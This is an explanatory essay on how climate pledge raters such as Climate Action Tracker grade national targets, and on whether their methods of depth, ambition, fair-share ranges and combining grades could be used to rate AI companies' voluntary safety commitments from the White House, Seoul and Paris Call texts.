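# Climate pledge ratings as models for rating frontier AI commitments

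## What is being graded when a voluntary pledge is graded?

A voluntary pledge is a public promise that no outside body can force its maker to keep. Nearly every government has made one about its greenhouse gas emissions, and since 2023 most companies that build the most capable AI models have made several about safety. People in climate policy usually call these promises pledges and people in AI policy call them commitments, and keeping the two words apart avoids some confusion.

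Outsiders can grade a promise even when nobody can enforce it. Several research groups do this for climate pledges. They can base their grades on a limit to global warming that governments have agreed on, and on scientists' estimates of which levels of emissions are compatible with it. Other groups now score AI companies, but governments and companies have never agreed on an equivalent limit for AI. How much of the climate raters' method would work without one depends partly on what they are grading, and "grading a pledge" can mean several quite different activities.

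### Climate pledges under the Paris Agreement

In the *Paris Agreement*, a 2015 treaty under the United Nations climate convention (UNFCCC), governments jointly undertook to hold global warming to "well below 2 °C" above pre-industrial levels and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5 °C, but they did not divide up the emissions cuts. Each country chooses its own emissions target and sets it out in a climate plan, called a nationally determined contribution (NDC), which goes into a public registry.

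A country must submit a new NDC every five years, after a collective review of progress known as the global stocktake. Each new NDC "will represent a progression" beyond the last and reflect the country's "highest possible ambition", given its national circumstances. Rich countries should lead with absolute emissions cuts across their whole economies, and poorer ones can move towards such targets over time. A government may revise its NDC between rounds with the aim of raising its ambition.

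Under Article 4, each country "shall" prepare and communicate an NDC and "shall" pursue domestic measures with the aim of achieving it, but the target itself is only something the country "intends to achieve". So a government breaks the treaty if it never files an NDC, but not if it files one, tries to meet it and falls short.

Negotiators had already tried a stricter design in the Kyoto Protocol, the earlier climate treaty, under which participants bargained collectively over binding targets. This probably kept out some large polluters, including the United States, according to the Harvard International Review's *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement* (updated in 2025). The Paris Agreement's looser design brought in more than 190 parties, but it also lets a country promise little and rely on other countries' efforts. Governments that fall short themselves may hesitate to criticise others for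 doing the same. Durkee observes in *Click and Commit World Order* that the only consequences of a failed pledge are reputational.

The treaty has no formula for calculating a country's share of the effort, and no official body is responsible for ruling that an NDC is too weak. The outside raters make these judgments instead.

### AI commitments from the White House to the Paris Call

The AI commitments have a shorter and messier history. In July 2023 the White House announced promises from seven companies, which AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* names as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. (AGORA is an online archive of AI governance documents.) The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) contains the eight commitments in full. The companies would:

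- "red-team" their models, meaning that testers inside and outside the company try to make them do harm
- share information about risks with governments and each other
- guard unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model
- reward outsiders who find flaws
- help users recognise AI-made audio and images
- report publicly on what their models can and cannot do
- prioritise research on risks to society
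- build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change

Anyone can check whether a company runs a bounty programme for flaws, but it is much less clear what would count as failing to "prioritize" research. The list of commitments contains no numbers. Commitments that mention particular models cover only generative models more powerful overall than any on the market at the time, and the companies intended the commitments to last until regulation on the same issues came into force. Some commitments involve outside oversight but give no detail on who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account, as the Associated Press noted the day they were announced, in PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements* (2023).

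Sixteen organisations agreed to a more demanding set, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. The signers included most of the White House group, plus xAI, Mistral AI and China's Zhipu.ai, and more had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each promised to publish a safety framework, which is a policy on how it will assess and limit severe risks from its most capable models. According to AGORA's copy of the Seoul text (2024), the framework should set thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable", explain how the company will stay below them, and commit the company "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it cannot.

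That is a real stopping point on paper, but each company picks its own thresholds, with input from its home government "as appropriate". It may define them by estimates of risk, by the safeguards in place or by what a model can do. The leading frameworks mostly use capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the company must add stronger safeguards. The signers also noted that their approaches "may evolve", provided they explain the changes in public. Each new NDC should go beyond the old one, but nothing in the Seoul text rules out a weaker framework next year. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning group that scores AI companies, reported that the largest of them had weakened key commitments, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

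The latest text is the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November 2026, which came out of a meeting hosted by President Macron and is unrelated to the Paris climate treaty. The developers that signed it commit to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to set up mechanisms for shutting models down, including during training and internal use. Together with governments and researchers, they also promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models and rapid alerts about serious incidents. The signers agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standardised format so that people can compare them, which would help any future rater.

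The published versions differ in their signatories and by one word in their text. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states and ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, and notes that the statement is still open. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, lists nine states, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and nine companies, omitting Sakana AI. In the Canadian version, the signatories see an urgent need for results in "transparency, incident reporting and risk management"; the Dutch version and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) add "verification". The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, and the signatories set no shared limits on risk, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms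 sign Macron's Paris Call*.

### Depth, compliance and ambition

If a rater finds that every signer kept its promises, that isn't necessarily good news. Political scientists debated the same issue about treaties in the 1990s. One school had found that states mostly comply with international agreements even when nobody punishes violations, and concluded that enforcement matters little. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?*, replied that states choose which treaties to sign, and tend to choose ones they can easily keep.

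They compare this with a sceptical school board member who wants to know whether cuts to rehearsal time have hurt the school orchestras. She goes to the concerts, counts few wrong notes, and decides that rehearsals are a waste of money. She has missed that the orchestras have switched to easier pieces, playing Haydn instead of Mahler.

The missing variable is depth, which they define for practical purposes as the extent to which a treaty requires states "to depart from what they would have done in its absence". Compliance is only whether the parties do what the text requires, however little that is. Their examples come mostly from arms control. The interim agreement from the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) froze American and Soviet launchers for intercontinental missiles at roughly the existing level, and SALT II allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent.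 The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s was by common consent the most ambitious arms control agreement ever written, and it also had the most compliance problems. For example, it capped converted aircraft carriers at 33,000 tons, but two American ones were closer to 36,000.

The same thing can happen with a climate pledge. Suppose a country's emissions are falling by 2% a year, or about 18% over a decade, because old coal plants cost too much to run and are closing. If the government pledges a 15% cut over that decade, it will more than meet the pledge, but the pledge will have changed nothing. A neighbour on the same trend that pledges 40% and achieves 35% will miss its pledge, even though it cuts emissions by about 17 percentage points more than it would have done anyway.

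Downs and colleagues model two states that start with tariffs of 100% and agree to lower them. Both gain from deeper cuts, but the temptation to cheat grows faster than the gain. In their numerical example, the threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to sustain a 5% cut, but even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%. A voluntary pledge has little to enforce it except embarrassment, so the model implies that most pledges people keep should be shallow. This argument applies only if the parties have a reason to cheat. If they only need to coordinate, such as on a common format for incident reports, high compliance without enforcement is not evidence that their pledges are shallow. Downs and colleagues concede that their case "fizzles" if most important agreements are of that kind.

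Downs and colleagues were writing about states, but their definition of depth fits companies well enough. The Seoul signers affirmed, among other things, that they would "implement current best practices", which had no depth for a company already following those practices. The promise not to deploy a model could be very deep if a company ever could not bring the model's risks below its own threshold. Depth is harder to measure for AI, though. Downs and colleagues suggest using the status quo or the existing trend as a stand-in for what would have happened otherwise. Emissions have a trend line, but there is none for how carefully OpenAI would have tested its models without the Seoul commitments.

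Ambition is easily confused with depth. Ambition is how demanding a pledge is relative to a stated benchmark of what somebody thinks ought to happen, whereas depth is relative to what would have happened without the pledge. A fast-growing country that promises to hold its emissions flat may depart far from its trend and still fall far short of what a 1.5 °C limit requires of it.

### Four things a rater can grade

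At a minimum, a rater can grade a pledge's wording by checking whether it includes a date, a base year, interim targets and a published plan. This takes only the document and a checklist, and it is largely how the Net Zero Tracker, a database of net-zero pledges, works. Grading the wording is useful for AI commitments too, because how much they require depends heavily on their qualifiers. The developers who signed the Paris Call will support independent evaluation of their models "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and, later in the same sentence, "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements", so a company could sign that commitment without changing anything.

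Grading ambition also requires a benchmark. Climate Action Tracker, a project of two research organisations, measures governments' actions and pledges against the agreed temperature limit and covers 32 countries that produce around 80% of global emissions, according to Climate Analytics' *Climate Action Tracker*. Such a rater can call a pledge insufficient even if it is perfectly worded and its maker is on course to keep it.

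A grade can also measure action, or whether the pledge's maker is doing what it promised. Most systematic work on AI commitments has graded action. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight White House commitments into a detailed rubric in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* and scored sixteen companies on their public disclosures. The average score was 53%. Because the scores relied on disclosure, a company that did the work without disclosing it lost marks, as did one that didn't do the work. The UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, describes a similar assessment in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). A civil society tracker checked compliance with the Seoul commitments after the February 2025 deadline for publishing frameworks, and found that six firms had fully met them, four had partly met them and six had fallen short. Both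 assessments measured companies against the text of the commitments, so shallow commitments would be easy to meet.

The last thing to grade is results, meaning whether emissions fell or AI became less dangerous, and whether the pledge contributed. Climate raters can at least see whether emissions fell, although it is difficult to work out why. In AI, the result people care about most is avoiding a catastrophe, and a few years without one are weak evidence that any particular commitment worked.

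The country with the closing coal plants would get full marks for action, and it would do very well on wording if it wrote its pledge carefully. It would probably fail on ambition, and its pledge would have produced no results. Readers therefore need to know which of these a high score measures.

### Borrowing the treaty or borrowing the methods

Many people have proposed a Paris Agreement for AI. In *AI needs its own Paris Agreement*, Ana Palacio (2026), a former foreign minister of Spain, wants to combine the treaty's voluntary commitments and regular updates with the inspections and limits of nuclear arms control. The legal study *Towards a Global AI Governance Framework Through Lessons from the Paris Agreement* proposes a hybrid of shared global goals, national autonomy and accountability among peers, with separate layers for separate domains. Others would copy the institutions around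 the treaty. The literature review *International AI Institutions* covers forty-nine proposals for new AI bodies, several of them modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for governments. The standard objection to an AI version of the IPCC is that almost two decades of international scientific assessments preceded the original, whereas researchers still disagree about some AI risks and often cannot get the data to study them. But the Tech Policy Press article *After Paris, What Future AI Summits Must Learn from Climate Change* points out that the annual UN climate conferences began while the science was still unsettled.

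These proposals all concern how to get promises made. A narrower idea is to borrow only the techniques outsiders use to assess climate pledges, and apply them to commitments AI companies have already made. Hardly anyone seems to have pursued this in print. Palacio comes nearest, calling for "mechanisms for assessing the credibility and impact" of commitments, but she does not describe one. None of these works applies a climate rater's actual procedure to an AI company.

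One likely reason is that AI has no agreed number to grade pledges against. A temperature limit implies a rough ceiling on total emissions. Modellers can turn that ceiling into pathways over time, and raters can convert every country's pledge into tonnes, add them up and compare the total with those pathways. Governments meant to produce something comparable for AI. At Seoul, 27 countries agreed to develop shared risk thresholds, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (2024), and these were to be defined at the Paris summit in February 2025. That summit "went the other way", TVC News said. Presentations on company safety frameworks took place in hotels around the city, according to *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* from RUSI, a British defence think tank. The Paris Call of November 2026 promises a common framework, with no thresholds yet.

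One company might set its threshold at a model that gives a novice any meaningful help towards a biological weapon, and another at a model that could design such a weapon unaided. Both could comply with the text of their Seoul commitments. A rater may well think the second company reckless, but has no agreed threshold to judge it by.

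## How does Climate Action Tracker turn a country's pledge into a rating?

Climate Action Tracker has graded governments' climate pledges since 2009. *Mid-year check on 2035 climate plans* (2025) reports that it assessed 40 countries by mid-2025. Its analysts convert each pledge into tonnes of emissions and compare the result with two benchmarks, one for cost and one for fairness. They then combine these results with grades for the government's current policies and, for rich countries, the money they give to other countries. *CAT rating methodology* (2021) describes the full procedure, which replaced a simpler one that year.

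### Converting the pledge into tonnes

Governments state their targets in different forms, and the Tracker converts all of them into total emissions in a target year, normally 2030. Climate Action Tracker's *Estimating national emissions* describes three common types:

- a cut from a past year's emissions, which analysts calculate from the country's latest emissions inventory
- a cut from a forecast of emissions without climate policy, which the government often supplies itself
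- a cut in emissions per unit of economic output (GDP), which analysts combine with a forecast of GDP

When a target depends on a forecast, the percentage alone can mislead. Suppose a country emits 500 million tonnes, has a GDP of $1 trillion and promises to cut its emissions per dollar by 45%. If its GDP grows to $2.5 trillion, it can emit 688 million tonnes and still meet the target. Mexico resubmitted the same percentage cuts in December 2020, but its forecast of emissions without climate policy had risen, so they allowed more tonnes. Climate Action Tracker's *Countries not taking further action to increase 2030 climate action* explains that the Tracker lowered the target's grade by one category.

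Analysts also remove forests and other land use from the calculation. Emissions and removals from land vary a lot from year to year, a fire can undo the removals, and some governments have used the removals to hide a lack of progress on fossil fuels. Excluding land use can change a target considerably. In 2020 South Korea restated its target as a 24.4% cut from 2017 levels. Climate Action Tracker put the real cut at 19%, after excluding land use and the credits South Korea planned to buy abroad.

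Some governments promise a range, such as 40–42% below 2010 levels. The Tracker usually grades the weaker end, 40%, because that is the least the government has committed to. If the range comes from uncertain data and not from the government's wording, the Tracker uses the middle, so the government isn't marked down for analysts' uncertainty about how to convert its promise into tonnes.

The Tracker also estimates what each country will emit under its current policies. Analysts start from published projections by governments, independent researchers or bodies such as the International Energy Agency, and add the effects of newer policies. If they expect political resistance or technical problems, they may assume a policy will achieve only part of its aim. The resulting estimate is usually a range too, and they grade the middle of it.

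### The cheapest route for the world

One of the two benchmarks is the modelled domestic pathway, which is the emissions a country would have if the world met a temperature limit at the least total cost. It comes from integrated assessment models, which simulate energy, land use, the economy and the climate together. The 2021 version used 414 scenarios from 13 such models, published alongside a 2018 report by the IPCC. Climate Action Tracker's *Modelled domestic pathways* describes how analysts get from these to a number for each country:

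1. They filter out scenarios that rely on too much carbon removal. The limits are 5 billion tonnes of CO2 a year in 2050 from burning plants for energy and burying the carbon, and an average of 3.6 billion tonnes a year from new forests in the second half of the century.
2. They harmonise the rest, adjusting each scenario so that it matches real emissions in 2015.
3. They downscale the results from five world regions to individual countries.
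4. They group the scenarios by how much warming each would lead to, and take the median for each country in each group.

Downscaling, which divides a region's emissions among its countries, involves the most guesswork. For energy, industry and waste, the Tracker assumes that each country's emissions per dollar of GDP converge on a common regional level by 2100. Suppose a country emitted 0.8 kg per dollar in 2015 and its region's figure for 2100 is 0.05 kg. On a smooth exponential curve, the country would be at about 0.49 kg in 2030. Analysts combine such figures with projected GDP to calculate each country's share of the region's emissions. They have to adjust the curve for energy because those emissions fall below zero before 2100 in most scenarios. Farming emissions don't follow GDP as closely, so the Tracker assumes that each country keeps its 2015 share of the region's total.

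The medians become the boundaries between grades. Scenarios in the 2 °C, 3 °C and 4 °C groups have at least a 66% chance of keeping warming below their group's level. For 1.5 °C, the Tracker accepts a 50% chance and allows a temporary overshoot that stays below 1.6 °C.

These pathways are probably too lenient on rich countries. Climate Action Tracker acknowledges that the models depend heavily on forests and other land in poorer countries to absorb carbon, and that they keep fossil fuels in use well after countries could have phased them out. It therefore treats the pathway as a ceiling for a rich country's emissions. Since September 2023 it has used pathways from the scenarios in the IPCC's sixth assessment, though its published description of the steps still covers the older pathways.

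### The fair share range

The cheapest route for the world may require a lot from a poor country that did little to cause the problem. The other benchmark is therefore the country's fair share, the part of the global effort that it owes under some principle of fairness. Governments have never agreed on a principle, and the Tracker doesn't choose one. It finds where a pledge falls among the views that researchers have published, according to NewClimate Institute, one of the organisations behind the Tracker.

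Its database began with more than 40 studies that the IPCC used in its fifth assessment. Analysts have since added newer studies and their own calculations, and removed studies that cover only energy or only CO2. Each study estimates how much a country could fairly emit in a given year. Climate Action Tracker sorts them into seven categories:

- responsibility: countries that emitted more in the past make larger cuts
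- capability or need: richer or more developed countries make larger cuts
- equality: emissions per person become the same everywhere
- equal cumulative emissions: each country's total per person over time becomes the same
- responsibility, capability and need together
- capability and cost: each country bears the same cost relative to its GDP
- staged approaches: countries take on commitments in stages, which depend on several indicators

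Every category gets the same total weight, however many studies it contains. Analysts then discard the lowest 5% and highest 5% of the weighted results, and the remaining 90% forms the country's fair share range.

A hypothetical country illustrates the effect of the weighting. Fifty studies have estimated its fair level of emissions in 2030. Ten are in the responsibility category, and their five lowest estimates are 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30 million tonnes. The staged category has one study, whose estimate of 105 million tonnes is the highest of the 50. The remaining 39 studies are spread over the other five categories, with estimates between 40 and 90 million tonnes.

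Each category has one seventh of the weight, or 14.3%. Each responsibility study therefore gets 1.43%, while the only staged study gets the full 14.3%. Counting up from the bottom, the first three studies make up 4.3% of the weight and the fourth brings the total past 5%, so the range starts at 25 million tonnes. Counting down from the top, the staged study passes 5% immediately, so the range ends at 105. If all 50 studies had counted equally, at 2% each, the range would have started at 20 and excluded the staged study. Weighting by category prevents a much-studied idea of fairness from dominating, but it can give a single study a lot of influence.

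*Towards a Methodology for Specifying States' Mitigation Obligations* (Ritz, 2022) calls this a "meta-equity assessment" and considers the Tracker's tool the best approach available. It is still a contested way to decide what is fair, because the seven categories can give very different answers for the same country.

### How a position in the range becomes a temperature

A fair share range is usually wide, so a pledge that falls inside it isn't necessarily good enough. The Tracker decides which parts of the range are good enough by asking what would happen if every government chose the same relative position in its own range.

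Call the imaginary country A, and suppose the world has only one other country, B, with a fair share range of 95 to 315 million tonnes. If both emitted at the bottom of their ranges, the world would emit 120 million tonnes in 2030, and if both emitted at the top it would emit 420. Suppose also that the world can emit 150 million tonnes that year and stay on course for 1.5 °C, 195 for 2 °C, and 300 for 3 °C. World emissions reach those levels when both countries are 10%, 25% and 60% of the way up their ranges. These positions become the boundaries between grades for both of them:

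| Grade | Warming if every country did the same | Position in range | A (million tonnes) | B (million tonnes) | World (million tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 °C Paris Agreement compatible | 1.5 °C | Up to 10% | Up to 33 | Up to 117 | Up to 150 |
| Almost sufficient | Below 2 °C, but not well below | 10–25% | 33–45 | 117–150 | 150–195 |
| Insufficient | 2–3 °C | 25–60% | 45–73 | 150–227 | 195–300 |
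| Highly or critically insufficient | Above 3 °C | Above 60% | Above 73 | Above 227 | Above 300 |

The real scale has the same grades, except that it separates "Highly insufficient" (3–4 °C) from "Critically insufficient" (above 4 °C). If A pledges to emit 60 million tonnes, its target is 44% of the way up its range and is rated "Insufficient". If B made the same relative effort, it would emit 191 million tonnes, the total would be 251 million, and warming would be between 2 °C and 3 °C.

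The temperature next to a country's grade is therefore hypothetical, not an estimate of the warming that the country will cause. It measures relative effort, so it puts large and small countries on one scale. A target graded "Insufficient" may be fair according to some of the studies, but warming would pass 2 °C if every country interpreted fairness that generously.

The grades have a similar meaning for modelled domestic pathways. A target is rated "Almost sufficient" if it lies between the country's 1.5 °C and 2 °C pathways. The temperature attached to a grade is the warming that would follow if every country's target were on an equivalent pathway.

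### Why the Tracker stopped relying on fair shares alone

Until 2021, Climate Action Tracker graded only targets, and only against fair shares. It says it changed this because emissions had kept rising, leaving the world much less carbon to emit, and every country now needed to start decarbonising, but many ideas of fairness still allowed poor countries to increase their emissions. The Gambia, Ethiopia and Kenya got good grades while their emissions grew or stayed high.

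Rich countries' fair shares could require them to cut emissions to around zero within a decade, which the Tracker considered highly unlikely or unviable if they made all the cuts at home. They could make up the difference by paying for cuts elsewhere, but the old grade did not count direct payments. It also did not reflect whether a government had adopted any policies to meet its target.

The redesigned method grades up to four things separately:

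- Policies and action: the emissions that analysts expect under current policies. The Tracker uses whichever benchmark gives the better grade, so that it doesn't expect a poor country to do more than its fair share without help.
- The target for emissions within the country's borders, which it compares with the modelled domestic pathway.
- The fair share target, meaning what the country will do with its own resources, at home or abroad. It compares this with the fair share range.
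- Climate finance, for developed countries only.

This separation lets the Tracker compare conditional and unconditional pledges with different benchmarks. A conditional pledge takes effect only if others do something first, usually if richer countries provide money. Many developing countries make an unconditional pledge and a stronger conditional one. The Tracker compares the unconditional pledge with the fair share range, since that pledge shows what the country will do by itself. It compares the conditional pledge with the modelled domestic pathway, since the country may reasonably need help to follow the cheapest route for the world. If a country has no conditional pledge, the Tracker gives its unconditional pledge both grades. If it has no unconditional pledge, the Tracker uses its expected emissions under current policies for the fair share comparison.

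To grade a rich country's climate finance, analysts first estimate the emissions it should help other countries cut, which is the gap between its fair share and its modelled domestic pathway from 2017 to 2030. They then divide the country's annual payments by its average annual gap to get a figure in dollars per tonne. Anything up to $17 is "Highly insufficient", and "Good" requires more than $67. The $17 threshold comes from governments' 2009 agreement to provide $100 billion a year in climate finance by 2020, assuming half would go towards cutting emissions.

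Current payments make up nearly three quarters of the finance score. The rest depends on whether payments are rising, whether the government has promised more, and whether it has stopped funding fossil fuels abroad. Climate Action Tracker concedes that nobody can yet say how much these payments reduce emissions. The finance score is the roughest part of the method. For example, Germany and Japan do much better if loans count as well as grants. The 2021 list of each country's share of the total obligation also can't be right as printed, because the shares for the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States alone add up to 109%.

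The Tracker also checks governments' net zero targets against a list of good practices, but the results don't affect the overall rating because the Tracker considers cuts by 2030 decisive.

### Combining the grades: Japan and Ethiopia in 2021

The combination rule is easier to follow with numbers, so let "Critically insufficient" be 1 and "1.5 °C Paris Agreement compatible" be 5. For each country, the Tracker does the following:

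1. It takes the better of the fair share target grade and the finance grade, if there is a finance grade.
2. It averages the result with the grade for the domestic or conditional target. This is the country's score for targets.
3. It takes the better of the two possible grades for policies and action.
4. It averages the scores for targets and for policies. If the result falls between two categories, the country gets the poorer one.

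Japan and Ethiopia were the Tracker's own examples when it introduced the method:

| | Japan | Ethiopia |
|---|---|---|
| Fair share target | Insufficient (3) | 1.5 °C compatible (5) |
| Climate finance | Critically insufficient (1) | Not rated |
| Domestic or conditional target | Almost sufficient (4) | Highly insufficient (2) |
| Score for targets | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Policies and action | Insufficient (3) | 1.5 °C compatible (5) |
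| Average of targets and policies | 3.25 | 4.25 |
| Overall rating | Insufficient | Almost sufficient |

Japan's plan did not say how much it would cut emissions at home and how much abroad, so the Tracker graded the same number of tonnes twice. The target rated one category lower on fairness than on cost. Japan's finance grade was the worst possible, but this did not affect its overall rating because the rule takes the better of the fair share and finance grades. Finance can therefore raise a weak fair share grade but not lower it.

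Ethiopia has emitted little in the past and has few resources, so the Tracker judged that fairness did not limit its emissions at all. Its unconditional target and its policies therefore got top grades, although its emissions were still set to rise. It missed the top overall rating because its conditional target was far above the cheapest global route.

Both countries had the same score for targets and ended up in different categories only because of their policies. Policies make up half of the overall rating, and each type of target makes up a quarter. The overall rating can therefore hide a weak target. By May 2025, Ethiopia's conditional target had dropped to "Critically insufficient", but its overall rating was still "Almost sufficient", according to Climate Action Tracker's *2035 NDC*. With top grades for everything else, Ethiopia would get that overall rating for any conditional target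 below the top grade.

Climate Action Tracker rounds the average grade down so that only countries with top grades in three areas can be rated "1.5 °C Paris Agreement compatible" overall: policies, the domestic or conditional target, and either the fair share target or finance. An average of 4.75, for example, becomes "Almost sufficient". Lower on the scale, rounding down means a country can improve one of its grades without changing its overall rating. The current version of its *CAT rating methodology* gives no temperature for the overall rating because that rating combines different kinds of grades.

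### Deciding whether a new target is really stronger

When a government submits a new target, the Tracker also decides whether it is stronger than the old one. According to Climate Action Tracker's *CAT 2035 Climate Target Update Tracker*, the label "did not increase ambition" covers targets that stayed the same or got weaker, targets that improved only marginally, and targets that look stronger on paper but are still above the emissions expected under current policies.

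The last of these tests comes close to measuring what Downs, Rocke and Barsoom call depth. Viet Nam's 2020 target was numerically stronger than its old one, but Climate Action Tracker judged that the country could easily meet it with existing policies. Russia's new target also allowed more emissions than its government forecast for 2030, so Russia could meet it without changing its expected emissions. Its grade was still due to rise from "Critically insufficient" to "Highly insufficient", because the new target dropped the weaker end of the range Russia had previously promised.

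Other governments changed little besides the form of their targets. Singapore replaced a target for emissions per unit of GDP with an absolute cap at the same level. Switzerland changed its target from a 50% cut to a cut of "at least" 50%. The Tracker gave Singapore credit for greater clarity and called the Swiss change positive, but it counted neither target as stronger.

The test measures depth imperfectly. If a government passes strong policies and then writes a target to match, the target will fail the test because it adds nothing to current policies, even if the government passed those policies in preparation for the pledge. The result also depends on the Tracker's uncertain projection of current policies.

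The Tracker has often accused governments that resubmitted an old target of breaking the Paris Agreement's rule on progression. But the treaty did not explicitly require a new pledge in 2020 from countries whose targets already ran to 2030. Carbon Brief's *Which countries met the UN's 2020 deadline to raise climate ambition* quotes Niklas Höhne of the Tracker acknowledging "a legal dispute on what is allowed".

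By December 2021 the Tracker had counted 23 stronger targets and 12 that were no stronger among the countries it analyses. Between 2022 and the UN climate conference of late 2024, it counted only 5 stronger targets and 37 that were no stronger. For the latest round of plans, with targets for 2035, it also checks whether each country's 2030 and 2035 targets are below the country's 1.5 °C modelled domestic pathway. A 2030 target that is only close to the pathway can still pass if the country could reasonably get from there to a 2035 target below it. Of the 133 countries the Tracker lists as having submitted a 2035 target, it analyses 55, counting each EU member separately, and only two have passed. Those two may still need to give or receive a lot of money before the Tracker would consider their contribution fair.

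### Adding the countries together

The Tracker's best-known number is its forecast of global warming in 2100 if governments continue their current policies or keep their promises. The temperature attached to a single country's grade is not a forecast.

Climate Action Tracker's *Global emissions and temperature* explains how analysts estimate global temperature from countries' targets. They add up the emissions of the countries they assess and use rougher estimates for the rest. Most targets stop in 2030, 2035 or 2050, so the analysts extend emissions to 2100 by assuming that each world region keeps the rank its emissions held among the IPCC's scenarios at the end of the known period. They then add emissions from shipping, aviation and deforestation, run a simplified climate model many times, and report the median result.

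Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026), published in November, gives four estimates:

| What governments do | Warming in 2100 | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Continue current policies | 2.7 °C | 2.2–3.4 °C |
| Meet their 2030 and 2035 targets | 2.6 °C | 2.1–3.2 °C |
| Also meet their binding long-term targets | 2.1 °C | 1.7–2.6 °C |
| Do everything they have announced, including net zero | 1.9 °C | 1.5–2.4 °C |

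Projected warming is only 0.1 °C lower under the 2030 and 2035 targets than under current policies. If a country's target is weaker than its current policies, the Tracker uses the policies instead, so targets that require no new action don't affect this estimate. Most of the further reduction in projected warming comes from promises about the more distant future.

*World goes over climate cliff* (Beament, 2026) reported that the estimate for current policies was 2.6 °C a year earlier and 2.7 °C from 2021 to 2024. Climate Action Tracker attributes most of the latest rise to updated historical data and refined projections, so a change of 0.1 °C from one year to the next can come from the method rather than from weaker policies. By comparison, removing the United States' 2035 plan and net zero target after the country left the Paris Agreement added only 0.06–0.07 °C to the Tracker's estimates.

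The November update also replaces the Tracker's "Paris-compatible" 1.5 °C pathways, which kept warming below 1.6 °C throughout the century. The Tracker now expects long-term warming to pass 1.5 °C around 2030. In its new "Paris-aligned" pathways, warming peaks at around 1.7 °C in the 2040s and falls back below 1.5 °C by 2100. Governments have not changed the treaty's temperature limit, but the Tracker had to decide for itself what that limit still requires of them after years of delay.

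## How much does the rating of a Paris pledge depend on the yardstick?

Climate Action Tracker and other groups grade countries against the Paris Agreement, and they can reach quite different verdicts even when they accept the same temperature goal. That goal doesn't specify how to measure one country's effort, so each rater has to decide whether to count tonnes, dollars or emissions per person, what to compare them with, and how much each country owes. These decisions can move a country from the top of a ranking to the bottom.

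### Three metrics, three winners

In 2016 the economists Aldy and Pizer published a framework for comparing what countries do to cut emissions. They define effort as a country's deviation from its status quo, and they count only changes that result from its policies, regulations or spending, not from luck. Effort in this sense is close to what Downs, Rocke and Barsoom call depth.

A metric should capture as much of a country's effort as possible, be easy to measure, and work for as many countries as possible. *The Road to Paris and Beyond* (2015) explains that these tests conflict. Changes in a country's emissions are easy to look up, but they may have little to do with its effort. The cost of its climate policies is closer to what people mean by effort, but it is hard to measure. Aldy and Pizer found that no metric did well on every test, and recommended using several together, as economists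 do when they judge the health of an economy.

*Comparing Emissions Mitigation Efforts Across Countries* (Aldy, Pizer and Akimoto, 2017) applied this approach to the climate plans of China, the European Union, Russia and the United States. The choice of emissions metric changes how the pledges rank, even before anyone estimates costs. In 2015 the United States pledged to cut emissions 26–28% below 2005 levels by 2025. Russia proposed a cut of 25–30% below 1990 levels by 2030, and China promised to cut its CO2 emissions per unit of GDP 60–65% below 2005 levels by 2030. The table converts each of these three pledges into the terms used by the other two. The conversions are rough calculations from national emissions data, not results from the paper. They assume that US GDP grows by 50% from 2005 to 2025 and that, from 2005 to 2030, Russia's GDP grows by 60% and China's becomes five times as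 large.

| Metric | United States | Russia | China (CO2 only) | Strongest pledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change from 1990 | About −15% | −25 to −30% | More than four times as high | Russia |
| Change from 2005 | −26 to −28% | About +10 to +20% | +75 to +100% | United States |
| Change per unit of GDP from 2005 | About −50% | About −25 to −30% | −60 to −65% | China |

Each country comes first on the metric it chose for itself. Russia's emissions collapsed with Soviet industry after 1990, so a target well below 1990 levels still left room for growth. American emissions rose between 1990 and 2005, so the country's cuts look larger when measured from 2005. China's economy was growing so fast that its emissions per dollar of output could fall by more than half while its total emissions nearly doubled. C2ES, an American climate policy think tank, had predicted this behaviour six years earlier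 in *Comparability of Developed Country Mitigation Efforts* (2009). It doubted that governments would ever agree on a formula for comparing efforts, and expected each to stress the metrics that most favoured its own position.

Rating pledges by emissions per person would change the results again, because the average American was responsible for more than twice the emissions of the average Chinese person in 2015. But this metric mostly reflects a country's wealth, climate and energy resources, so a poor country, or one with plenty of hydropower, can do well on it without any climate policy.

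### Forecasts that governments write themselves

If effort means departing from the status quo, the natural metric is the gap between a pledge and a forecast of emissions without it. Many developing countries state their pledges this way, as a cut from "business as usual". But nobody can observe business as usual, and the government making the pledge often writes the forecast.

Türkiye promised to cut its 2030 emissions by 41%, but from a forecast of 1,175 million tonnes, which makes the target about 695 million tonnes. The country emitted about 524 million tonnes in 2020, so the pledge allows an increase of roughly a third. Mexico's resubmitted pledge had the same weakness, because it kept its percentages while the forecast they were measured against went up.

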